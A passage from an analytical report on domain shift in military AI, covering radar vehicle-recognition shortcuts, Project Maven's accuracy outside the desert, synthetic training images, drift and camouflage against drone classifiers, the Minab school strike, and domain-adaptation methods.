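| ATRNet-STAR, trained on two scenes, same scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, trained on two scenes, three new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

In the MSTAR background test, the network received only a 16-pixel-wide border from each image, with the vehicle removed, but still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time. It must have learned to associate each vehicle with the ground or the recording conditions in its images. Radar researchers have known about this shortcut in MSTAR since 2004, but the details of the data collection that might explain it are not public.

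The vehicle-only score of 98.5% shows that the vehicle is enough to identify the type, but not that a network trained on complete images relies on it. In an earlier MSTAR experiment cited by Shaya, Belloni and colleagues trained a network on complete images, then removed the surroundings only from the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, nearly as far as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). The blacked-out areas, which were new to the network, may have caused part of that fall.

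ATRNet-STAR criticised MSTAR for using a single grass field and recorded vehicles in several places, but models can still take the shortcut of identifying a vehicle from the ground around it. One likely reason is that the standard test uses images chosen at random from the whole collection. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so many test images probably have a close match in the training data, showing the same vehicle on the same patch of ground.

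The last two rows of the table come closest to the conditions of a military deployment. The network was trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on the same vehicle types at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Removing the background raised accuracy to 30.8%, so the new backgrounds were themselves causing some of the errors.

Background explains only a small part of the fall, since the vehicle-only network's accuracy dropped almost as far, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Its images also still contained terrain. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fits in a 45-pixel box, so about two-thirds of the square was ground or shadow. Echoes that bounce between the ground and the side of a vehicle may also change with the surface. Cutting out the vehicle before recognition is therefore a useful way to check the effect of background,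 but it does little to prevent the fall in accuracy.

Training first on radar images did not clearly help. SARATR-X, a general radar model, learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 unlabelled radar images, while the other network was first trained on photographs. On both standard tests, the two scored about the same on complete images, but SARATR-X scored four to six points higher when the vehicle was removed. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that filling in radar images teaches a model a lot about terrain. In new scenes, SARATR-X was right 16.8% of the time, less often than the network first trained on photographs. The official ATRNet-STAR results reverse that order, so the ranking is uncertain, but neither model performed well in new scenes.

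A buyer who compared only the headline scores would have found the two models equal. The background-only and vehicle-only tests that reveal the difference require two extra training runs.

### Distance to the nearest training angle

Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR to separate the effect of viewing angle from the effect of more data. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, taken from one, two or three depression angles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks trained at a single angle. Where the training and test angles match, the figure comes from training-set images held back from training.

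| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88 | 55 | 41 | 22 |
| 30° | 59 | 88 | 71 | 30 |
| 45° | 47 | 72 | 89 | 42 |
| 60° | 30 | 39 | 50 | 83 |

Across all 14 combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. The number of training angles made almost no difference. At 15°, networks trained on one angle averaged 57.9%, those trained on two averaged 57.5% and those trained on three averaged 56.3%.

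Training on images from an angle far from the test angle could even reduce accuracy. In the test at 45°, a network trained only on images from 30° was right 71.0% of the time. Replacing half of its training images with images from 15° lowered accuracy to 63.9%, while replacing half with images from 60° left it nearly unchanged at 71.3%.

This result may not apply directly to planning data-collection flights. The study fixed the total number of images, so each added angle left fewer images for the others. It did not test the case where an air force flies an extra pass and adds images without removing any. Angular distance also doesn't fully explain the scores, which ranged from 37% to 73% at a distance of 15°. Steep views were the hardest, and no network scored above 42% at 60° without training at that angle.

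Shaya's untested explanation is that shadows, layover and the brightest reflecting points all change fastest at steep angles. Simple geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. For the 2.5-metre-high vehicle, layover grows by 0.8 metres between 15° and 30° and by 1.8 metres between 45° and 60°. The shadow shrinks by 5 metres over the first interval and by about 1 metre over the second.

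Armies usually have images of most vehicles from most angles, with gaps for new and rare ones. To imitate this, the study trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60° and ten other types at 15° only, then tested them on all 40 types at 60°. The networks correctly identified 68.6% of images of the 30 types, which would look fairly competent to a user, but only 9.0% of images of the other ten. Accuracy had been 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°.

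More data on some vehicles had thus made the networks worse at recognising others. The networks had probably learned another shortcut. In training, only the 30 well-covered types appeared in 60° images, so the look of a 60° image counted as evidence against the other ten. The networks misclassified 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the well-covered types. When the angular difference was 15° instead of 45°, accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

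The paper calls these errors confident but reports no confidence scores, only counts of the labels the networks assigned. The networks also could not answer "unknown". Shaya proposes a safeguard based on the viewing angle, which an operator normally knows. The system would compare this angle with that of the nearest library image of each candidate type and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. It would have to check every type that might be present, because the type it names will usually be one the library covers well at that angle. If the list of possible vehicles is long, a large share of images could go to analysts. A vehicle missing from the library would trigger no warning.

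### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, publicly described a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the recogniser had performed well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

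The software's estimate of its own accuracy worried him more than the low score did. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said. An operator who trusted that figure would expect 10 errors in every 100 identifications but would get about 75.

Simpson blamed the people who had supplied "the wrong training data", not the algorithm. This is a reasonable explanation for the low accuracy and agrees with the radar results, but it explains the misplaced confidence less well. Training on overhead images would have helped with that view, but would not by itself have lowered the stated confidence on the next unfamiliar view. Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

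The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once in this test, and his account does not show how much each contributed to the result. He did not give the number of images, the score before the change or the score expected from guessing. In the radar study, networks were right 22% to 30% of the time after a 45° change of angle, but the similarity to his 25% may be a coincidence.

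The usual remedy is more varied data, but this is hard to apply here. Military images are scarce, and even a large collection may lack variety. According to Defense One, an air force may hold huge amounts of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, because it never needed them before.

### Project Maven outside the desert

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for military image recognition come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with software and which later became a wider targeting system. According to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30% in images with snow or cloud cover, or when the software was searching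 for a new type of object.

Later reports changed the conditions under which accuracy was said to drop. In March 2026 Air Force Times wrote that accuracy drops "below 30%" in bad weather or poor visibility, applied the figures to objects in general instead of tanks, and attributed them to Pentagon data. Other reports mention only snow. These versions omit the new type of object, although it is the clearest case of domain shift of the three conditions. Cloud can hide a tank from anyone, while a tank on snow may be easy for a person to recognise but hard for software trained on desert images.

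Bloomberg gives no score for soldiers on the same snowy or cloudy images, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the software and how much from poor images. The figures also leave out false alarms.

Manson, who has since published a book on Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that software that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. A review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, gives the earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70%.

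In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software failed to recognise objects in snow, and it did not distinguish intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, so analysts could not use it to assess damage. Scores began to recover after the Americans collected new satellite images and the suppliers retrained the software, but that took time. In the Carnegie Endowment interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the software was not adapted to snow or tanks when the invasion began.

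All these figures are old. Bloomberg reported that the Maven platform went through more than fifty rounds of improvement in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, and image models in general have improved greatly since. None of the 2026 accounts gives a current score for Maven, but they describe continuing problems at sea. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and the resulting software could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

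Bateman and Manson report that recognition software running on the drones themselves had not been successful either. This was partly because deliveries were late and the software was difficult to fit to many kinds of drone, so the lack of success can't be attributed to inaccuracy alone.

Ukrainian figures also differ. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of military targets because the targets are camouflaged. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry's figure is 70%, but the two don't necessarily conflict, since Matviyuk was talking about drones that home in on a target and the ministry was talking about help with identifying targets.

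### Simulated training images

When developers lack real images from a new theatre, they can make synthetic ones. They can place a three-dimensional model of a vehicle in a virtual landscape and render it from any angle, in any weather, with the correct labels already attached. They can also use an image generator. But models trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this loss the synthetic-to-real gap and treat it as a form of domain shift. Its causes include differences in lighting, texture, sensor behaviour and background clutter.

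Fokkinga and colleagues measured the gap on their fifteen types of military vehicle. They scored detection by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the types. A detection counts if the box the software draws overlaps the true box by at least half. After training on 2,250 simulated images, a detector scored 26.6 on real photographs. After training on eight real photographs of each type, 120 in all, it scored 62.9.

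As the table shows, simulated images were much more useful when added to real ones. The generated pictures required no further real images because the researchers had trained the image generator on the same eight or 24 photographs.

| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
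| Real, simulated and generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, simulated and generated from vehicle outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Eight photographs per vehicle type, with every kind of artificial image added, did about as well as 24 photographs alone. When the researchers used a text prompt to request a vehicle at a three-quarter view, half hidden by boulders, the image generator tended to draw it from the front and in full view. They then gave the generator outlines from the three-dimensional models to control the angle. This raised the score by 3.6 points with eight photographs per type but by only 0.9 with 24 (bottom row).

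The test photographs came from the same web collection as the real training photographs, and most are close-ups, so some of the advantage of training on real images comes from their similarity to the test images. The results do not show that 24 web photographs would prepare a detector for small, distant vehicles seen from a drone. Images simulated from a drone's height might be more useful for that task.

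It is still unclear why a few real images help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on simulations learns shortcuts from flaws in the rendering, and that real images correct these shortcuts. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine edges and textures into objects. If so, a few real images could change how the network combines these features without it having to relearn them.

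The same review reports that varied simulations often help more than realistic ones. Developers who apply this finding randomly vary lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses, even to unrealistic extremes, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range. A test on thermal images shows a limit to this approach.

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, made 20,000 artificial thermal images of small drones against the sky and landscape. They compared training detectors on these with training on 100 real thermal images, and tested the detectors on 3,000 others. They used a stricter version of average precision, which is higher when the detector's boxes fit the drones closely. The strongest detector scored 46.3 when trained on the artificial images, 69.8 on the real ones, and 71.3 on the artificial images followed by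 the real ones.

Weaker detectors gained more from the combination. One model of the widely used YOLO family rose from 59.3 with real images alone to 65.6 with both. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, scored 1.2 with 100 real images, 28.7 with artificial images and 36.4 with both. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the strongest detector's gain of 1.5 points could be due to chance.

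The size of the gap also depends on how precisely the task requires the detector to locate the drone. When a predicted box only had to overlap the drone by half, the strongest detector scored 88.0 when trained on artificial images and 97.2 when trained on real ones. That may be good enough to alert a guard, but less so for aiming a weapon. The test also somewhat favored the artificial images, because they showed much the same makes of drone as the real test images.

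By one measure, the complete artificial scenes were more than three times as diverse as the real test images, because the generator drew detailed terrain and foliage that a thermal camera often blurs into a low-contrast background. But the simulated drones glowed almost evenly, while a real drone is warmer in some places than in others. The sharpness of heat edges within a drone varied more than four times as much in the real images. Liiv and colleagues had varied the backgrounds widely but had not simulated the physics of the sensor, and the varied backgrounds did not make up for the unrealistic heat patterns.

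Adding almost 20,000 ordinary colour photographs of birds to the artificial images made the training set less like the real thermal images, by the researchers' measure of distance, but raised the strongest detector's score from 46.3 to 52.2, probably because birds resemble drones in shape and size. The improvement shows that a developer cannot choose training data simply by picking the set that looks closest to the target domain. Under the looser rule for boxes, however, the detector's score fell from 88.0 to 83.9. The test images contained no birds, so the experiment does not show whether the detector would mistake fewer birds for drones.

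Thermal cameras also differ in how they compress their measurements into 256 shades of grey, because manufacturers use their own methods, which adjust to the scene. The real training images differed from the real test images in overall brightness about 60% as much as the artificial training images did. A unit that replaces its thermal cameras may therefore need new training images even if the drones, landscape and weather stay the same.

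## Change over time and deliberate change by an enemy

A model can lose accuracy even when it is used in the same place and with the same sensor as its training data, because the world keeps changing after the data are collected. Often the change is unintended, as when an office installs new software that alters its network traffic. Researchers call this drift. An opponent may also change something on purpose to avoid recognition. Records can also go out of date, causing a system that relies on them to give a wrong answer even though its model works properly.

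### Drift in network data

Drift is easier to measure in computer networks than on a battlefield, because software logs every connection with a date and time. In one volume of *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined two common tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware (hostile software). They found distribution shift in the standard datasets for both tasks and concluded that it significantly limits how well AI performs them. The shift was easier to detect in some datasets than in others.

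RAND recommends a segmentation test for any AI-based security system. Engineers divide the data by date, train the system on an early segment and test it on later ones. Suppose a detector trained on January's records catches 95% of the intrusions in other January records, 92% in February's, 89% in March's and 86% in April's. It loses three percentage points a month, which RAND would call its data decay rate. If the unit needs to catch at least 80%, the detector has a shelf life of about five months before it needs complete retraining.

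An ordinary test could miss this decline. If engineers shuffle the whole year's records and hold some back at random, the training data include examples from every month, so the score is a poor guide to performance next month. In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi (2026) notes that researchers usually report results from a single split into training and test sets, and that operators often read a detector's confidence scores as probabilities without checking them. A segmentation test is better, but the shelf life it gives is a projection based on last year's pace of change. That pace may not hold, since a new intrusion tool can appear in a day.

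As an additional check, Steier and colleagues recommend standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of measurements without labels. Suppose 70% of the connections in the training data lasted less than two seconds, but only 45% of this week's did. If no other cut-off gives a larger gap, the test statistic is 0.25. But with 100,000 connections in each set, even a gap of less than one percentage point is statistically significant, so the test will often detect changes too small to matter. It also compares only one type of measurement at a time, and it cannot show whether the detector still gives the right answers.

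One response to drift is to train only on recent data. Steier and colleagues point out that when data must be recent to be useful, there is less to train on, which limits how good the model can become. For example, a unit that labels 10,000 records a month and discards everything older than six months will never have more than 60,000.

Detectors that flag unusual network traffic can be trained without examples of attacks. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) knew of no benchmark that tested such detectors on data that shift over time, so they built one from a long-running collection of network traffic. Drift can make these detectors raise far more false alarms. If a network carries a million connections a day and the detector flags one in a thousand, its users get 1,000 alarms. If a software update then makes 2% of harmless connections look unfamiliar, they get about 20,000 more. A team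 with time to check 1,000 alarms a day could then check fewer than one in twenty.

The malware half of RAND's study involves more than drift, because some malware writers rewrite their code so that security software will not recognise it. A segmentation test measures the total loss in performance but cannot separate the part caused by deliberate change. The difference matters for planning because an opponent who notices that a new detector works has a reason to change sooner.

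### Striped trucks

In June 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes and swirls. Ukraine was then expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front. Experts told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that the paint was probably meant for image-recognition software rather than human eyes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that such software learns to associate shapes, textures, markings and colours with each type of vehicle. Russian vehicles often share the same camouflage and markings, so the software learns these too.

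Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. This is a covariate shift, because the paint changes the image but not the correct label. But in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his laboratory, Humphreys says any one paint job would have "a brief shelf life". Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the Russians could then change the pattern, and the cycle would start again.

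Retraining might even make striped trucks easier to find than plain ones, since few other vehicles have stripes. The retrained model could then rely on the stripes and do worse when they disappear, unless its developers keep plenty of plain trucks in the training data.

The expert explanation is plausible, but neither Humphreys nor De Cubber gave detection rates for striped and plain trucks, and both described what such paint can do to a classifier in general. The effect on actual strikes depends on how much of the search the software does. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, said that a human always authorises a strike. A person looking at the video would have little trouble recognising a striped truck. But the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring, can pick out possible military targets for the operator to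 confirm or adjust. One operator can supervise several drones, and so may never look at a truck that the software fails to mark.

Russia had already tried cheap visual deception in 2023, when satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings of its strategic bombers. US defence officials later cited the tyres as an example of how a simple physical change can interfere with image recognition. Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground at their bases. The outlines are meant to cause false alarms and the stripes to cause misses, so a single accuracy figure would not show which deception was working.

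Older forms of camouflage may matter more than stripes. Three months before the striped trucks appeared, the Ukrainian drone maker Ihor Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of military targets because of camouflage. He also told Military Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". His figure is one manufacturer's estimate, without a count or a definition of a capture, and it probably reflects two different problems. A net may make a truck look unfamiliar to the software, which more training images could fix. Or it may hide so much of the truck that the camera records nothing recognisable, in which case retraining will not help.

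The evidence from Russian drones is older and more limited. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets striking some artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them going after camouflaged military targets. Published combat footage is selective, so the lack of such examples proves little. As of mid-2025, neither side was using AI-guided drones at scale, and both have developed the technology since.

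### The race between change and retraining

Humphreys's cycle can be turned into a simple model. Let T be the number of days between one change of appearance and the next. Let R be the number of days the other side needs to respond, which is the sum of the time to collect images of the new appearance, label them, train the model and deploy it. The model has high accuracy, a, on appearances it has learned and low accuracy, b, on new ones. After each change, accuracy is b for R days and then a until the next change. If T is longer than R, average accuracy is

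a − (a − b) × R ÷ T.

If T is equal to R or shorter, every update arrives too late and accuracy stays at b.

Suppose a is 80% and b is 30%. The table gives the average accuracy for different speeds on each side.

| Appearance changes every | Response takes 28 days | Response takes 14 days | Response takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 55% | 67.5% | 74% |
| 28 days | 30% | 55% | 67.5% |
| 14 days | 30% | 30% | 55% |
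| 7 days | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Only the ratio of R to T matters in the model, so an army can offset an opponent who changes twice as often by halving its response time. Suppose a 14-day response consists of six days of collecting images, three of labelling, one of training and four of testing and deployment. If the opponent's appearance changes every 28 days, halving the training time raises average accuracy by less than one point, while halving the collection time raises it by more than five. Faster computers are therefore of limited use to an army that lacks images, which is one reason for the interest in shared battlefield data platforms.

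Collection is also the step an army controls least. If developers need 3,000 images of a new pattern and drones bring back 500 a day, collection takes six days. But when only the first few trucks have the new pattern, the drones may bring back 20 a day. Someone also has to notice the new pattern before collection can start, which may take a while if the only symptom is that the software marks fewer trucks.

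The model leaves out several things that favour the side doing the recognising. After retraining on stripes, swirls and a few other patterns, a network may learn to give less weight to paint, so that b rises with each round. The opponent also needs time to paint a new pattern on many trucks, and the people who chose it cannot see the drone's software. They have to judge the pattern by their losses, which also depend on many other things. But the model also assumes, often wrongly, that each update restores full accuracy without harming performance on older appearances. Brave1's spokesperson said that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" while Ukrainian developers adapt, but without figures for T and R, this does not show who is ahead.

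The same reasoning applies to language, which can change much faster. Two people who suspect that someone is listening can agree on a new word for a weapon in one conversation. This is a concept shift, as with soldiers' slang. Unlike conspicuous stripes, an innocent word in a phone call gives neither software nor a human listener an obvious reason to collect examples. The response may therefore take a long time, and the speakers may have changed the word again before it is ready.

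Context can still reveal what a code word means. In the test described earlier, researchers replaced drug terms in tweets with the names of Pokémon characters, and large models flagged 59% of the relevant posts. However, the other words in those tweets still pointed to drugs. Two people who exchange code words and little else would give a model much less context.

### The strike on the school in Minab

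On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Other counts differ somewhat, and a United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. The Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry on 23 October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The account below therefore relies mainly on officials who spoke to reporters, several of them about an unpublished review.

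The accounts agree that the main fault was in US databases. They listed the building as part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, which it had once been. Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official database of military targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Planners reportedly used a seven-year-old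 image. US doctrine provides for an optional check on the intelligence behind a proposed strike, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one.

People who might have caught the error had left. According to Torpey, the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the site before the launch.

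AI's role is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a military target for the first day. By this account, people had already described the school as a base, so the software neither found it nor made that mistake. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is not clear why.

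According to Bloomberg, as cited by Torpey, Palantir says that others are responsible for the data in its software and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence the software caused the error. Two people who know its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a proposed strike and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some. These features show that software can make such checks, but not that Palantir had promised them earlier or that they would have caught this error.

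In a television interview in October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denied that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. He also said that 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks to plan and that one person can now plan them in four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may spend longer checking the intelligence, but this pace seems to leave little time for checking at the planning stage. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, suggested roughly 1,000 military targets on the first day. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sankar, since software can rank a list of candidates while officers decide what to strike. Sankar says the Pentagon has since replaced Claude with other models.

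Several former officials blame people. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. This only partly defends the software, because its purpose was to let people approve strikes faster. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day, with more than 1,000 strikes, left less time for extra confirmation.

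But speed cannot be the whole explanation, because staff had years to correct the entry, and reviews long before the war had also missed the change. The UN mission also looked beyond the software and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack without doing everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective.

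### How a stale record differs from a failing model

When a recogniser trained in the desert fails in snow, the camera's input is accurate and the fault lies in the rule the model learned. At Minab, according to published accounts, the input was wrong because the record described the school as a Revolutionary Guard base. Even a perfect rule for ranking those bases would have ranked the school among them.

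An investigator can distinguish an outdated record from a software fault by correcting the input and running the system again. If Maven still recommended the school after receiving an up-to-date description of the site, the software would have a fault of its own. Otherwise, the record was to blame. No result of such a test is public. The two faults also need different remedies. A recogniser that cannot interpret new satellite images needs retraining, but retraining would not have helped Maven with a record that nobody had updated.

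A stale record can be described as a kind of concept shift, since the entry stays the same while the right answer changes. But retraining on newer cases could teach a model only how often old entries are wrong, not which ones. Suppose that 1% of listed sites change their use each year. After seven years, about 7% of the entries are wrong (1 − 0.99⁷), or 68 in a list of 1,000. A model could learn to lower its confidence in every seven-year-old entry by that amount, but it still couldn't distinguish a site that had become a school from the 932 sites that had not changed.

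Both faults arise because the world has changed since the data was collected, and in both cases the output looks normal. A test can also miss both for the same reason. Testers who compared Maven's recommendations with the official database would have marked the school as correct, just as testers who use only desert images will miss failures in snow. To catch either fault, testers need a recent observation from a separate source.

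Some targeting experts hope that software will compare each entry with public sources such as Google Maps and send contradictions to an analyst. This might have worked at Minab, where the school was on the map. Many other sites have no website or map entry, so the software would have to interpret recent satellite images of them using a recogniser that can itself fail in an unfamiliar place.

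## Adapting a model without labels from the new domain

A drone unit that moves to a new front can record thousands of images on its first day, but people may need weeks to label them. Unsupervised domain adaptation adjusts the model to the new images using labels only from the source domain. If it works, the unit can update its model without waiting for new labels, which matters when the enemy keeps changing appearance. It can also make the model worse, and without labels the unit may not notice.

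Many of these algorithms follow the logic of the error bound described earlier. They lower the divergence by making the source and target data look more alike, and they assume that the joint error stays small.

### Giving old examples new weights

In importance weighting, introduced earlier, the weight of a training input x is

w(x) = p_target(x) ÷ p_source(x).

Importance weighting multiplies the error on each source example by w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x), so an input that is four times as common in the target domain as in the source domain counts four times. The weighted average error on source data then equals the expected error on target data, provided that the right answer for each input has not changed.

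Take the invented classifier that picks out posts about troop movements. Suppose its developers have 10,000 training posts, of which 5% are informal, and the intelligence unit's stream is 80% informal. Each formal post gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and each informal post gets 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. One mislabelled informal post now does as much damage as 76 mislabelled formal ones. Statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

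(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² ÷ (9,500 × 0.21² + 500 × 16²) ≈ 780.

The developers paid for 10,000 labels and now have the precision of about 780.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target domain must occur in the source data. If none of the training posts had been informal, the formula would divide by zero. Likewise, reweighting desert photographs cannot supply examples of tanks in snow.

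Developers can't count how often each possible image occurs, so they often train a second classifier to tell source images from target images and convert its odds into weights. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a source image an 80% chance of coming from the target domain, that image's weight is 4 (0.8 / 0.2). When the domains are very different, a few source images that resemble the target can receive nearly all the weight.

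In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 adaptation methods on 51 shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. On real data, most reweighting methods scored about the same as training on the source data without adaptation. They suspect a lack of overlap between the source and target data, especially in the images. The tuning procedure then often chose settings that made all the weights nearly equal, which is effectively no adaptation. One reweighting method, which assumed normally distributed data, cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 54% to 11%.

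Weights also have less effect on a flexible model, which can fit the common and the rare examples at once. A simple model can't fit them all, so the weights determine which ones it fits best. On artificial data with a pure covariate shift, reweighting clearly helped linear classifiers but did little for more flexible ones. Reweighting is therefore probably better suited to a small classifier of network connections than to a drone's vehicle detector.

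### Making the two domains look alike

If a new thermal camera makes every image brighter, correcting for the brightness may work better than new weights. The simplest alignment methods shift and rescale a model's features, the numbers it computes from each input, until their average and spread match in both domains. These methods had some of the best average rankings in *SKADA-Bench*. One raised accuracy in sorting newsgroup posts from 59% to 82% and at least matched plain training on all eight real datasets. But on artificial data in which only the class proportions changed, it lowered accuracy from 85% to 73%.

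Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, explain this kind of failure with a single-measurement model. Suppose a sensor's readings average −2 for trucks and +2 for tanks, each with a standard deviation of 1. If trucks and tanks are equally common, the best rule is to classify every reading above 0 as a tank, which is wrong 2.3% of the time. In a new theatre the average reading is 1 instead of 0, and an alignment method moves the threshold to 1.

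If the sensor now adds 1 to every reading, moving the threshold this way is correct and reduces the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. But the average would also be 1 if the sensor had not changed and tanks now made up 75% of the vehicles. The same move would then raise the error from 2.3% to 11.9%, because the best threshold would be slightly below 0 and the method would have moved it the wrong way. Here, a full plot of the readings would distinguish the two cases, which have the same average.

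Even a real shift may be too small to correct, because the method estimates the new average from n readings and that estimate has random error. In this example, moving the threshold helps only if the shift is larger than about 2.24 ÷ √n, which is 0.45 for 25 readings and 0.11 for 400.

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, learns a more complicated alignment. A feature extractor, F, turns each input into features. A label classifier, C, uses them to predict the class, and a domain classifier, D, uses them to predict whether the input came from the source or the target domain. Training looks for

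min over F and C, max over D, of [label loss − λ × domain loss].

The label loss measures C's errors on the labelled source examples, and the domain loss measures D's errors on inputs from both domains. The number λ sets how much weight alignment gets. Training adjusts D to reduce the domain loss, F to increase it, and both F and C to keep the label loss small. Ideally, the features no longer contain the snow or sand that would reveal the domain, but still describe the turret, which C needs to recognise a tank.

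Aligning features can fail badly when the class proportions differ between domains. Suppose half the vehicles in the source data are military, but only 5% in the target domain are. If the features are perfectly aligned, the classifier C receives the same mix of features in both domains, so it must label the same share of vehicles, r, as military in both. The error rate is at least the gap between r and 50% in the source domain and between r and 5% in the target domain, so the two error rates add up to at least 45 percentage points whatever r is. If training lowers the source error to 2%, the target error must be at least 43%.

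Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general limit of this kind that also covers imperfect alignment. For these proportions, their formula gives a minimum combined error of only about 10 points. The direct argument from the shares gives a much higher minimum.

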